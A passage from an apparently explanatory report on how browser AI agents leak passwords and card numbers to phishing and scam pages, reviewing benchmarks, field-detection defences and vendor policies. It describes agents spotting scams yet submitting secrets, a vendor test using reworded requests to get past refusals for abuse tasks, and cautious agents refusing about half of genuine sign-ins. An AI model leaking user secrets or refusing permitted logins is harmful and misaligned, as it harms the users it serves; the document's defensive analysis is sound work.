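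With no privacy guidance, agents sent the most sensitive details to the attacker in 54.5% of sessions with Haiku and 93.1% with Gemini. The researchers had a separate model judge whether the agent had voiced suspicion of the site in its reasoning. Agents that had voiced suspicion still submitted sensitive details in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% for agents that had not, according to the paper's abstract. In one case, Llama 4 Scout handed over the social security number, card number and security code, then reported that it strongly suspected a scam.

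The study also reports that agents leaked nothing on the ten harmless sites, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacks caused the leaks. This may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because they define a leak as a sensitive value reaching an attacker's server, and a harmless site presumably has no such server.

Newer models seem much less likely to give away secrets. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites that victims and authorities had reported, and tested six models on them, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents completed the scam's final step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. They completed it in only 2% of cases when it involved credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet, compared with 28% when it was a payment. No agent submitted a password, code or recovery phrase that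 the user had included in their own message.

Newer models can still leak credentials. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 49.9% of the phishing pages in *CredLeakBench* when the user asked for a sign-in, but credential phishing fooled it in only 6% of cases in *ScamWorld*. The tests differ in where the evidence of fraud is. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave every scam site in *ScamWorld* a visible sign of the fraud before the final step, so an agent could find it by reading. Most of the false pages in *CredLeakBench* look right, so the agent has to notice the address and know what it should have been. In *ScamWorld*, hiding the address from the agents made little difference, and only 3.2% of the warnings they gave relied on the address alone.

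Current models are good at noticing suspicious content on a page but weak at checking which site they are on. This leaves them vulnerable to competent phishing pages, which don't look suspicious.

Even on pages with visible signs of a scam, agents sometimes noticed the signs and continued. In 220 of the 492 cases where a scam succeeded, the agent had named a specific risk. Most agents that voiced a concern and continued gave the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. The same models identified 97% of the scams when asked directly whether a site was a scam, but they stopped and warned the user in 75% of cases during a task.

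The password-manager company 1Password found a similar gap with its own benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*. Some models recognised phishing sites almost perfectly when asked, but could still carry out the scam when given an inbox, a browser and a password vault. 1Password sells software that controls what agents can do with passwords, so it has an interest in the result, but the independent studies had similar results.

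### Advice in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be careful, and sometimes it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams. In the three models tested, the share of successful scams fell by 24 percentage points, while the share of genuine tasks completed fell by only 3. Roy and colleagues tested three kinds of advice. Averaged over the four models, the leak rate fell from 72.7% to 62.4% with a one-line reminder, 51.9% with a phishing checklist, and 49.4% with an instruction to stop and consider before each submission. With Llama 4 Scout, even the strongest advice only reduced the rate from 82.3% to 77.4%.

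In *CredLeakBench*, asking agents to be cautious reduced leaks but also made them refuse many genuine sign-ins. When the user asked GPT-5-mini to check a link before signing in, its leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its refusals of genuine sign-ins rose from 0% to 46.9%. Sonnet 5's leaks fell from 32.8% to 7.8%, while its refusals rose from 1.0% to 51.6%. Some of these refusals were in a sense correct, because the user had told the agent to go ahead only if it was confident, and in half of the scenarios it had no official domain to check the link against.

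General advice makes an agent less willing to act but gives it no new information. If a page shows signs of fraud, the advice can prompt the agent to take them seriously, with little harm to genuine tasks. But if a fake page differs from the genuine one only in an address the agent can't verify, a more cautious agent will refuse both more often. That is why giving agents the official domain helped where general advice didn't.

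### A check outside the model

Ordinary software can compare two domains without error, but a model told to do so can still get it wrong. When given the official domain and an instruction to compare it with the page's, GPT-5-mini leaked credentials in 22.4% of phishing cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 54.7% and Llama-3.1-8B in 71.9%.

A form-filling tool could compare the page's origin with the one stored for the account and refuse to type if they differ. Judging by how *CredLeakBench* defines its eight warning signs, this check would catch seven of them. These include the unencrypted pages that almost every model failed on, because "http" and "https" addresses have different origins. The check would miss the eighth sign, a certificate warning, because the origin is correct, so the tool would also have to refuse until the browser accepted the certificate. The origin check would also have stopped the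 false logins that Guo and colleagues built, if the tool had no password stored for the false page's address.

The comparison doesn't depend on the agent becoming suspicious. Roy and colleagues argue that defenses shouldn't rely on that suspicion and should instead intercept the submission itself, at a point the agent's reasoning doesn't control.

A check outside the agent isn't necessarily a good one, though. Wu, Hong and colleagues compared several defences against attacks they had designed. Safety instructions in the agent's prompt reduced successful attacks the least. Their own program, Supervisor, which examines each action before it runs, reduced successful attacks by 78.1% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.7% to 79.0%. Two other programs that examined each action lowered completion further, to 72.4% and 74.7%.

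Supervisor uses a language model to check whether a page contradicts the background information and whether an action exceeds the user's goal. It missed some contradictions on pages with a lot of text, and when the user's request was as vague as "complete the form", it sometimes let a request for private information through. The test also favoured Supervisor, because the researchers had built the attacks around the two kinds of inconsistency it looks for. An origin comparison checks much less, but a model's mistakes can't affect the result.

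A tool can't always check a site against the origin stored with a password. There may be no stored origin, because the user is signing in for the first time or has never saved the password. The tool can then detect that a password is about to go to rail-tickets.example, but not whether the railway owns that site or whether the user's task needs a login at all. In those cases, a default block can only stop the agent and ask the user.

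If the agent asked for permission every time, it would leak no credentials without the user's consent, but it would also interrupt every genuine sign-in. Over the 1,000 sign-ins in the example, the user would see 99 genuine requests for each fraudulent one, which would likely teach them to press "Allow" out of habit.

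## How software recognises a sensitive field

Asking the user before every entry would interrupt them too often, so a default block has to pick out sensitive entries. On rail.example, the tool should block the password but let the agent fill in the station, travel date and passenger's name. It can recognise a sensitive field by its type, autocomplete hint, name and label, and by the text the agent is about to enter.

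### The password type

HTML, the language of web pages, has a special type of text box for passwords that shows dots instead of the typed characters. It is the best single signal of a password field, because login pages have a strong reason to use it: the password would otherwise be readable on screen. The examples in MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value* also use it for PINs and social security numbers, which a tool should probably block anyway.

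The tool has to look up a field's type in the page itself. Password boxes have no specific accessibility role, so a list of roles and labels may show one as an ordinary text box called "Password".

The type can also change while the page is open. Many sites have a "Show password" button that turns the password box into a plain text box. Firefox regularly saved the contents of plain text boxes to disk to restore them later, and these could include passwords the user had chosen to display. MattN, a Mozilla developer, proposed in *Expose a chrome-only API indicating whether an &lt;input&gt; was ever type=password* that the browser remember whether a box had ever had the password type. Firefox has done so since version 66, and a form-filling tool needs to do the same.

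This memory doesn't help if the site uses two boxes. Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, in *No boundaries for credentials*, studied scripts that record what visitors do on a website and try to leave out passwords. The login page of PropellerAds and the registration page of John Lewis each kept a copy of the password in an invisible text box, which replaced the password box when the visitor pressed the button to show the password. The text box had never had the password type, so the scripts collected the password even from visitors who never pressed the button.

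### Standard autocomplete values

HTML has no special type for one-time codes or card numbers. A site can identify them with the `autocomplete` attribute, which tells the browser what belongs in a box. MDN's *autocomplete HTML attribute* lists the standard values, and these are the ones that matter here:

- `current-password` and `new-password`
- `one-time-code`
- `cc-number` for the card number
- `cc-exp`, `cc-exp-month` and `cc-exp-year` for the expiry date
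- `cc-csc` for the card security code

An expiry date is of little use to a thief without the card number, but it's a good sign that the agent has reached a card form.

A field's `autocomplete` attribute can hold several values at once, such as `billing cc-number`, so a tool that looks for exactly `cc-number` would miss that field. A field without the attribute takes the value of the form around it.

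The autocomplete attribute is optional, and sites often leave it out or set it to "off". MDN's example of "off" is a card number field. A web.dev lesson on autofill also uses "off" for a one-time code field, since there is no point in saving a code that works once. A tool therefore can't treat "off" as evidence that a field isn't sensitive.

Relying on this attribute alone has failed in practice. *No boundaries*, an earlier study by Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan, found that FullStory, a company that records website visits, left out card numbers in fields marked `cc-number` but collected them from forms without that mark. On the site of the clothing shop Bonobos, FullStory received the full card number, expiry date and security code, letter by letter, as the customer typed.

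### Names and labels

A text box on a web page usually has a name in the page's code and a label that people can read. Mixpanel, an analytics company, skipped any text box whose name contained "pass". Englehardt and colleagues tested that rule on 36,972 password boxes from a crawl of about 50,000 sites and found that it would miss 15% of them. It missed "pwd", the third most common name, and translations such as the Portuguese "senha" and the German "Kennwort".

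All of these boxes had the password type, so a tool that checked the type would have caught them. The 15% measures how often the name fails as a fallback, for example after a "Show password" button has changed the type. The researchers published this figure in 2018, and it may be different now.

The same rule also blocks too much. The name of the railway's `passenger_name` box contains "pass". Mixpanel's list included "exp" for expiry dates, which also matches "experience". Univerx's *Preparing forms for cobrowsing* describes software that lets support staff see a customer's page but hides any box whose name contains "card" or "auth", which would include boxes for a loyalty card or a book's author. Support staff can work around a hidden box, but an agent that can't enter the passenger's name can't buy the ticket.

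Matching whole words stops "pass" from matching "passenger", but a tool still has to find "password" inside `userpassword`. The LastPass and 1Password browser extensions had much better word lists than Mixpanel, with translations in several languages, and lists like these are a sensible place to start. Some words are still ambiguous. "Code" might mean a discount code or a one-time code, and in India a PIN code is a postcode.

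### The text itself

The text the agent is about to enter is the only signal that doesn't come from the page. Checking it also catches a card number about to be entered in the wrong box, such as the railway's comments field.

Most card numbers satisfy the Luhn checksum, a test designed to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the test doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10.

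The doubled digits in 4111 1111 1111 1111 are the 4 and seven of the 1s. They become 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight digits are 1s and add 8, so the sum is 30 and the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the sum would be 31 and the number would fail.

For any first 15 digits, only one of the ten possible last digits makes the checksum total a multiple of 10. One in ten random digit strings therefore passes, and so do many order and tracking numbers. Mobile phone serial numbers always pass because they use the same checksum, and they have 15 digits, like American Express card numbers.

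Besides the checksum, a tool needs to check the length and the first digits, which identify the card network. The pattern Mixpanel used accepts 16-digit numbers that begin with 4, 51 to 55, 35, 65 or 6011. About 17% of random 16-digit strings match it, and about 1.7% match it and pass the checksum. But lists of first digits go out of date. Mixpanel's omits UnionPay cards, which begin with 62, and Mastercard numbers that begin with 2. It is still worth asking the user about a number that passes the checksum but matches no known network.

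Passwords and one-time codes have no distinctive structure. Six digits could be a code, a date or a booking number, and a password can be any text at all. The tool can recognise a password only if it already has a copy to compare it with.

### The test as pseudocode

The test below combines these signals. "Block" means that the tool applies the default block, and "ask" means that it waits until the user says what the field is for.

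```
check(field, text):
    result = what the field will contain after this call

    # strong evidence
    if field.type is "password", or ever was:            block
    if field.autocomplete includes a password,
       one-time-code or card value:                      block
    if field.name or field.label contains a secret term
       ("password", "pwd", "cvv", translations ...):     block
    if the site or the user has marked field sensitive:  block
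    if result contains a stored secret:                  block
    if result looks like a card number:                  block

    # doubtful cases
    if the tool cannot identify the field:               ask
    if field.label is only an ambiguous word ("code"):   ask
    if result has 12 to 19 digits and passes luhn:       ask

    allow

looks like a card number(s):
    digits = s without spaces and dashes
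    return length and first digits fit a card network
           and luhn(digits)

luhn(digits):
    total = 0
    for each digit d, with position counted from the right, from 1:
        if position is even:
            d = 2 * d
            if d > 9: d = d - 9
        total = total + d
    return total is a multiple of 10
```

On rail.example, the passenger's name and travel date pass every line and reach "allow". The password box stops at the first line, even after someone presses "Show password". The test card number stops wherever the agent tries to enter it.

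The tool checks what the field will contain after each entry, because an agent can enter a number in parts. Some legitimate forms also split a card number over four boxes. Four digits on their own look harmless, so the tool should join neighbouring boxes before it applies the card check.

### Payment boxes in frames

On many checkout pages, the card boxes belong to a different site from the rest of the page. They sit in frames, which are web pages displayed inside another page. Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and its document *Autofill across iframes* estimates that about 20% of payment forms span several origins. In its example, a shop at https://merchant.example asks for the cardholder's name and the expiry date on its own page. The boxes for the card number and security code are in two frames from a payment company at https://psp.example, which keeps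 those details away from the shop. Sites usually style such frames so that customers don't notice them. The example also has a frame from an advertiser, with a box named "account".

A shop's page can show the label "Credit card number" next to a box named `num` that is in a frame from another origin. A script running in the shop's page can't read that frame, so a tool built that way would not find the box. A tool that works through the browser's own controls can read the frame, but it has to connect the box to the label outside. If it can't, it should ask the user.

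To identify which site a field belongs to, the software has to use the origin of the frame that contains the field. If it used the address of the whole page, it would treat an advertiser's field embedded in a shop's page as the shop's.

When a user picks a saved card, Chrome fills a field only if it has the same origin as the page or the field the user selected. It doesn't fill passwords across frames, and it avoids filling card numbers across origins. A tool that fills a whole form in one call could easily follow the same rules.

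Showing users the frame's origin may not help much. In *Eligibility for autofill* (2023), a review by the Technical Architecture Group of W3C, the web's main standards body, a Google engineer said there were over 900 payment companies and gave secure-magenta1.be2bill.com as one example of their addresses. Few shoppers would know whether that address belongs on a checkout page. A reviewer objected that users wouldn't know who was getting their card details. Another Google engineer replied that people who type into a frame by hand don't know this either, which is true, although they have at least looked at the page.

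### Agents that see only a screenshot

When an agent gives only screen coordinates, a program that controls the browser can look up the element there, or the one with keyboard focus, and run the usual test for a sensitive field. This doesn't work on a remote desktop or on a page that draws its form as a picture.

An image model might recognise the box instead, but current results are discouraging. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on screenshots from a set of 4,080 that agents had taken during real tasks on Android phones and PCs. On average, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained private information 89.0% of the time on Android and 63.3% on PCs. They found only 52.9% of the individual private items on Android and 13.5% on PCs, where screens are denser.

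These figures don't apply directly to sensitive fields, because the items were information already on the screen, and each counted as found only if the model got the text nearly right and marked its position closely. An empty box with "Password" next to it is probably easier to spot. Still, the PC result is too low to rely on a model to decide what to block. When the tool can't identify the field, it can check the text for card numbers and stored secrets, and it should ask the user about anything else.

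### Secrets with no standard mark

MDN's list of `autocomplete` values has none for recovery phrases or API keys, and a site may well ask for either in a plain text box. A recovery phrase is a series of words, often 12 or 24, that restores a cryptocurrency wallet, so anyone who has it can take the money. An API key lets a program use an account.

Software can sometimes recognise a secret from the text itself. Most recovery phrases use words from a public list of 2,048, so 12 of them in a row are hard to mistake for ordinary writing, and many API keys begin with a fixed prefix. A fuller test would check for both. But a security answer such as a mother's maiden name looks like any other surname, so software can recognise it only from the field's label.

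### Every way of entering text

The test doesn't protect a field if the agent can enter the same text in a way that skips the test. Besides its form-filling tool, Playwright has one that types into a single element. That element can be an editable area that isn't a form box and has neither a type nor an `autocomplete` value. The tool can press Enter after typing, so a check that runs after the call would come too late. Agents can also press single keys, paste from the clipboard and choose an expiry month from a menu.

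Some developers write a simple rule that searches the model's request for the word "password". This misses a request to type into element "e5", because that request doesn't contain the word. The rule has to check the element that "e5" stands for.

The check therefore belongs where text reaches the browser. It will still miss scripts that run inside the page, which can change a box directly or send its contents elsewhere. A tool that allows such scripts should at least search them, and any web address the agent opens, for card numbers and stored secrets. This search won't catch a script that assembles the number as it runs, so a cautious developer would turn page scripts off for tasks that involve secrets.

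Checking every entry needn't slow the agent down much. Supervisor, a model-based defence by Wu, Hong and colleagues, added only 7.7% to the running time, and comparing a few strings takes far less time.

### Marks from a site that may be hostile

The site controls every field's type, `autocomplete` value, name and label. An honest site has reason to set these correctly, because browsers and password managers depend on them, but a phishing site can ask for a password in a plain text field marked as a street address. A misled model may well describe the field as a street address too, so the tool shouldn't rely on the model's description either.

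For this reason, a site should be able to make a field more protected but never less. Suppose each signal gives 0 for allow, 1 for ask and 2 for block. The tool then uses the highest:

*decision* = max(*type*, *autocomplete*, *name and label*, *text*)

Adding a signal can raise the maximum score but can't lower it. If a page marks a password box as a street address, the box's type still gives a score of 2. Univerx works similarly, since its guide explains how sites can hide more boxes but describes no way to reveal boxes the software hides automatically.

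Without this rule, an attempt to add protection can expose a password. WP Engine, a web hosting company, put FullStory's "hide" mark on the password box of its login page. According to Englehardt and colleagues, the mark changed how FullStory's script classified the box, and the script began to collect the keystrokes typed into it. FullStory fixed the bug and said it had affected less than 1% of sites.

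Chrome is introducing a setting that lets a page choose which of its frames may receive autofill. Starting with Chrome 153, due in October 2026, Chromium plans to show a warning when a suggestion would fill a field where the setting is off. A form-filling tool could also block filling in that case, but it shouldn't treat "on" as permission, because a fraudulent shop would turn the setting on for its own frames.

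The site's marks are therefore useful mainly on honest sites. On a phishing page, the tool depends on the text check and on comparing the page's origin with the one stored for the account. Neither check would detect a new password that the tool doesn't hold if it were entered in a box with a misleading label.

### Wrong blocks and misses

Failing to recognise a sensitive field doesn't always do harm. If the tool misses the password box on the real railway's site, the agent signs in without asking and leaves some extra copies of the password behind. On a fake version of the site, the same mistake gives the password to a thief.

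Suppose, as a rough example, that a user loses 10 seconds each time the software wrongly blocks a field, and that one in 20 missed sensitive fields leads to a theft that takes three hours to sort out. The user then loses an average of 10,800 / 20 = 540 seconds per miss. If *p* is the probability that a field is sensitive, blocking it saves time on average when *p* × 540 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 10, which is true when *p* is above about 1.8%.

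Taken literally, this would stop the agent far too often. At 2%, the user would see 49 needless questions for each useful one. A practical threshold must be higher, perhaps 10% or more, though nobody seems to have measured the right level.

For recording scripts, Englehardt and colleagues recommended hiding every entry by default and listing the safe exceptions. A website owner loses little when the entries in a recording are hidden, but an agent booking a train ticket under the same rule would have to ask before filling in the station, the date and the passenger's name. It also couldn't take its list of safe boxes from the page, because a hostile page would add its own boxes to the list. A list of safe text would work better. If the user has asked for a ticket to Lyon on 14 March, the agent can type "Lyon" and "14 March" into any box on the site, because neither gives anyone access to anything.

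## What current products block by default

Companies can enforce a rule about passwords and cards in the model's training or instructions, in the code of the tool that does the typing, in the browser, or in a policy that an administrator sets for a whole organisation. The choice matters because text on a web page can sway a model but not ordinary code. Vendors often don't explain which part of a product enforces which rule.

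### Rules that depend on the model

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers the company's browser extension and lists actions that Claude may never take, whatever the user permits. These include handling "sensitive credit card or ID data", making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. Other actions need the user's explicit permission, including entering "potentially sensitive information" into a website.

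For other actions, the user chooses between three modes:

- **Manually approve:** Claude asks before each action.
- **Automatically approve:** an automatic review checks each action, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when needed.
- **Skip all approvals:** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

"Automatically approve" is the default in the Cowork side panel, which Max and Team subscribers already have and Pro subscribers are due to get. If the review keeps blocking Claude, the software goes back to prompting the user about every step.

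On rail.example, Claude would need permission to type the password and would have to leave the payment to the user. The ban on purchases also applies to paying with a card saved in the railway account, which a rule about card numbers would not cover.

Anthropic's description of "Skip all approvals" conflicts with its second list if both are taken literally. According to the description, Claude never pauses to ask in this mode, but according to the list, it needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information, such as a password, "regardless of your permission mode".

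These statements could be consistent if the mode turns off only the approval prompts and the automatic review. Claude might then still stop and ask in the chat because of its training or instructions. That would leave only the model protecting the password, in the mode with the fewest other safeguards. Alternatively, the extension's code may still intercept sensitive entries, and Anthropic may have described the mode too loosely. The guide is unclear on this, so users have no guarantee that their passwords are protected under "Skip all approvals".

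Some of the other rules need a model's judgement. For example, Claude may not complete "instructions from emails or web content", and no simple program can tell a malicious instruction from an ordinary "enter your date of birth". Anthropic also doesn't define "potentially sensitive information". Anthropic has also changed its lists. In an earlier version, it prohibited card data but allowed permanent deletions with explicit permission. It has since prohibited those deletions too.

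OpenAI has asked for confirmation at logins since its early work on agents. OpenAI designed one of its first models for operating computers to check with the user before entering login details. Its current advice to developers is more flexible. OpenAI suggests three levels of control, which developers can write into an agent's instructions:

- The user must take over for the final step of changing a password, and to get past a browser's warning about an insecure connection.
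- The agent must ask immediately before it confirms a financial transaction or creates lasting access such as an API key.
- The agent can log in to a site the user asked it to visit without asking again, if the user's first message explicitly allows it.

Treating a password change as riskier than a login makes sense, since a mistake could lock the user out of the account. But a login approved in the first message is safe only if the model later recognises the right site. If the user approves a login at rail.example and the agent ends up at rail-tickets.example, which belongs to a different company, only the model's judgement can stop it from entering the password there.

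OpenAI also advises developers to group several imminent, well-defined risky actions into one confirmation. This reduces interruptions, but one approval could then cover both a password and a card number, which a per-call allowance would prevent.

### Rules in the tool's code

OpenAI's own products enforce more of their rules in software. In October 2025, the company released ChatGPT Atlas, a macOS browser with a built-in agent. It set 9 August 2026 as the target date for discontinuing it, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. The agent features moved to a cloud browser, a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. These have different rules, so whether ChatGPT can enter a password depends on which one the user has open.

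In July 2026, OpenAI told users that a task in its cloud browser would stop if a website required them to sign in. On 25 August, the company added a sign-in form, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

At a supported login page, the agent now pauses and the user enters the username and password in a form that sends them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI states that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address. The user therefore does the typing even if the agent is confused, but the phishing check can make mistakes.

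OpenAI doesn't describe such a form for card numbers. At the railway's checkout, the user would presumably take over the browser to type the number, and ChatGPT would ask for confirmation in the chat before paying.

Users can also choose when ChatGPT needs permission to open a website in its cloud browser. By default, it asks before opening any new site. Users can instead let it check the address and ask only if the site seems unsafe, or let it open every site without asking, which OpenAI advises against. Under all of these settings, ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before a payment.

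The Chrome extension for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in the browser where the user is already signed in. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Codex asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for one chat or permanently. The approval applies to a host name such as example.com, which doesn't include the scheme (http or https), so the approval alone wouldn't distinguish the encrypted site from an unencrypted copy.

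OpenAI describes no block on password or card fields in the extension. It advises users to avoid sending secrets through browser tasks unless the task requires it and they are there to review each prompt. Browsing history has a stricter rule: Codex requests permission for each use and offers no "always allow" option. This is close to a per-call allowance and would suit passwords at least as well.

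Developer tools tend to leave the protection of passwords and payment cards to whoever builds the agent. The documentation for Playwright's form tools describes no block on sensitive fields and no request for approval. Placeholders for secrets are optional.

Having no default block on passwords is reasonable for a tool that developers use to test their own sites with invented accounts, where a block would only get in the way. But if someone connects the same tool to an agent that works in real accounts, it will type real passwords too, and the builder has to notice that the block is missing.

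### Rules in the browser

A browser can protect stored passwords by never giving the agent access to them. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) announced a preview of an agent in Edge in which the model couldn't use the browser's form-fill data, including passwords. The agent also couldn't bypass the page Edge shows when it blocks a suspected phishing site.

In the consumer version that followed, Microsoft's assistant Copilot also has no access to autofill data, saved passwords or the browser's wallet while it is browsing, according to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*. The workplace version, which Microsoft offers as a limited preview, has no access to saved passwords or payment methods either, and it pauses for confirmation before sensitive actions.

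This protects the passwords saved in the browser, but nothing in these rules prevents Copilot from typing a password the user has put in the chat into a password box. Microsoft says that when a task needs payment details, Copilot asks the user to provide them, and the user can take control of the tab and type them in. A user who misreads that request might type the card number into the chat, where Copilot would see it.

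Copilot also uses the browser's cookies, so it is already signed in wherever the user is. At its "Balanced" setting, which Microsoft recommends, it works on popular, commonly trusted sites without asking first. At "Strict", it asks before working on any site. At both settings, Copilot is designed to seek the user's attention for actions such as buying something.

With the user's permission, Google Password Manager can use stored passwords to sign in on behalf of Gemini in Chrome without sharing them with the agent, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The permission stays on a list of sites until the user removes it, so it also covers later sign-ins. This is more convenient than a per-call allowance but gives the user fewer chances to notice a login that the task doesn't need.

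Chrome also requires confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites. Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the browser checks the address against a fixed list, so a page can't influence the result. Parker describes the safeguard for payments less firmly, writing that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase and ask for permission or have the user complete it. Google still lists buying something without permission among the agent's possible mistakes.

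Chrome also limits the origins on which its agent can act. A separate function, which doesn't read web content, decides whether each origin is relevant to the task. This should prevent an agent buying a train ticket from typing into an unrelated site. It may do less against a copy of the railway's site at rail-tickets.example, because the copy seems relevant even though the railway doesn't own it.

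In the full design, the agent can't see frames from origins outside the list. A checkout with card fields in a payment company's frame would work only if the function approved that company too. Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the origins where the agent can act.

The evidence on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, is thinner because it comes mostly from press reports of company announcements. Comet stores passwords and card details on the user's device, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. This keeps them off Perplexity's servers, but the assistant might still be able to enter them. In LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*, the company's chief executive says Comet asks the user's permission before the assistant makes a transaction. The user can also browse manually or let the assistant browse once, according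 to *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI).

If every product follows its published rules, a traveller buying the ticket on rail.example could expect roughly this:

| Agent | At the login | At the checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Claude asks before typing the password | The user enters the card and pays |
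| ChatGPT cloud browser | The user fills in OpenAI's sign-in form | The user probably enters the card, and ChatGPT asks before paying |
| Gemini in Chrome | Gemini asks before the password manager signs in | Gemini should ask the user to approve or finish the payment |
| Copilot in Edge | The user enters the password | The user enters the card, and Copilot asks for supervision |
| Comet | Not clear from published reports | Comet asks before paying |

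The products agree most about payments. All five vendors want the user involved before any money is spent, though only Anthropic prohibits its agent from making the purchase. They disagree more about logins, probably because logins are much more common and refusing to log in ends most tasks early.

### Rules set by an employer

Administrator controls mostly determine which websites an agent can use. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can restrict Claude to approved sites or block particular ones, whatever the individual user has permitted. In the workplace version of Edge, they choose the sites where Copilot can act. Perplexity's business customers have similar controls, and their administrators can also decide which kinds of action Comet Assistant may take (Morales, *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*).

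A list of allowed or blocked sites is easy to enforce because the software only has to compare addresses. It can keep an agent away from the payroll system or from any site the company hasn't approved. On an approved site, though, it can't block the password box while allowing the search box.

Some companies also use data-loss rules, which restrict where confidential information can go. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that Google's paid business version of Chrome applies these rules to agents as well as employees. An agent also can't open or export data that its user isn't authorised to see. These controls could catch a customer's card number on its way to an outside website. They help less when an agent enters the employee's own password on the correct site, because the employee is authorised to use it there.

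### Tools that websites offer to agents

A block on filling in form fields doesn't cover an agent that never uses the form. The Web Model Context Protocol (WebMCP), which Google is testing in Chrome, lets a website offer tools that an agent in the browser can call directly. A railway could offer a tool that books a ticket from a date and two station names, and if the user were signed in with a saved card, a single call could charge it.

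The protocol's safeguards therefore concern the action. Google (2026) asks developers to mark a tool with `consequentialHint` if it does something significant or irreversible, such as booking travel or transferring money. The agent or the browser can then ask the user before running the tool. The draft specification also includes `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a tool request input from the user while it runs. The railway could use this to have the traveller personally approve the 62 euros.

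The website sets these marks, so a fraudulent site can misuse them just as it can mislabel a form field. Google (2026) advises people who build agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or its `readOnlyHint` mark clearly indicates otherwise.

The first half of that advice is a good default, but the exception is risky because the same document warns that sites may hide malicious instructions in tool descriptions. As with form fields, a safer agent would ask for confirmation when a tool sets `consequentialHint`, but wouldn't skip confirmation because a tool sets `readOnlyHint` unless it had another reason to trust the site.

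### Refusals and missing features

A test by the company hCaptcha suggests that agents often fell short of their vendors' published rules. *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports the results for five agents: ChatGPT Atlas, Claude Computer Use, Gemini Computer Use, Comet and Manus, a general-purpose agent. The testers asked the agents to carry out 20 common kinds of abuse, such as testing stolen cards and impersonating a customer to a support desk. They first asked in plain English, then reworded the request, and finally tried very basic tricks to get past a refusal.

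hCaptcha counted 81 completed tasks out of 89, excluding cases that didn't apply. It recorded only two refusals, both by Comet, but 16 cases in which the agent lacked a necessary feature. Atlas, for example, couldn't inject cookies into a browser. Three of the agents filled in card forms with made-up expiry dates and security codes, so the form itself evidently didn't stop them.

The numbers warrant some caution. The categories don't add up to the totals, since Claude Computer Use completed all 18 of its cases and also had three missing features. hCaptcha sells bot-detection software, so alarming results help its business.

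In hCaptcha's scenarios the user was the abuser, so the test didn't measure default blocks, which protect an honest user from a careless agent or a hostile page. Claude Computer Use is a tool for developers, so its results don't show that Claude in Chrome breaks its published rules. Atlas no longer exists, and the models have changed since October 2025.

The difference between a refusal and a missing feature matters for passwords and cards. A missing feature can protect users very well, but only until the vendor adds it. OpenAI's cloud browser couldn't leak a password while it had no way to sign in. That protection ended on 25 August 2026, when OpenAI replaced it with a form that hides the password from the model. If a vendor adds a feature without a rule to replace the lost protection, its users are less safe and may not notice.

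### What blocking costs

The most obvious drawback of default blocks is that they can leave tasks unfinished. Before August, ChatGPT's cloud browser could compare trains on rail.example but couldn't buy a ticket that required an account. Google's assistant Gemini Spark, which can work in a remote browser, still stops when it needs to log in to an account and waits for the user to take over.

Vendors advertise these agents for use while the user is away, when a few seconds of typing can become a long delay. If the traveller starts the task at 11 p.m. and goes to bed, an agent that reaches the login two minutes later waits until morning, and the 62-euro fare may be gone by then.

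Signing in at the start of the task would avoid most of that wait. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps the session, so the user doesn't have to sign in again for later tasks. But the session cookie then sits on a remote computer, as Notebookcheck points out, and the agent has access to the account for longer.

Agents also stop when they don't need to. Google warns that Gemini may ask the user to take over a step that Gemini can normally do. Anthropic's automatic review interrupts less often than manual approval, but it uses more of the subscriber's usage allowance. Users annoyed by the interruptions can choose "Skip all approvals" in Claude or unrestricted access in ChatGPT. A strict default may protect people less than a milder one if it leads them to choose these settings.

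Anthropic limits this danger by having Claude ask before it enters sensitive information, even if the user has chosen "Always allow actions on this site". A traveller can therefore stop approving every click on rail.example and still be asked before Claude enters a password. This seems better than a single permission for everything.

The other drawback is that users may paste the password into the chat. OpenAI's warnings against this suggest that it expects people to try. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often they do. Users are probably most tempted when an agent reports that it can't sign in and offers no other way to continue.

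Users bypass much of the protection in these products when they paste in a password. Edge can withhold its saved passwords and Chrome can keep its password manager closed, but the model already has the pasted text, as it did in tests by Ukani and colleagues with an invented user, Sarah.

How much a block disrupts the user depends heavily on what the agent offers when it stops. OpenAI's form lets the user continue within seconds, and a password manager such as 1Password can fill in the details. If the agent simply refuses, the user has a reason to look for a way around the block.

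## What a per-call allowance should require

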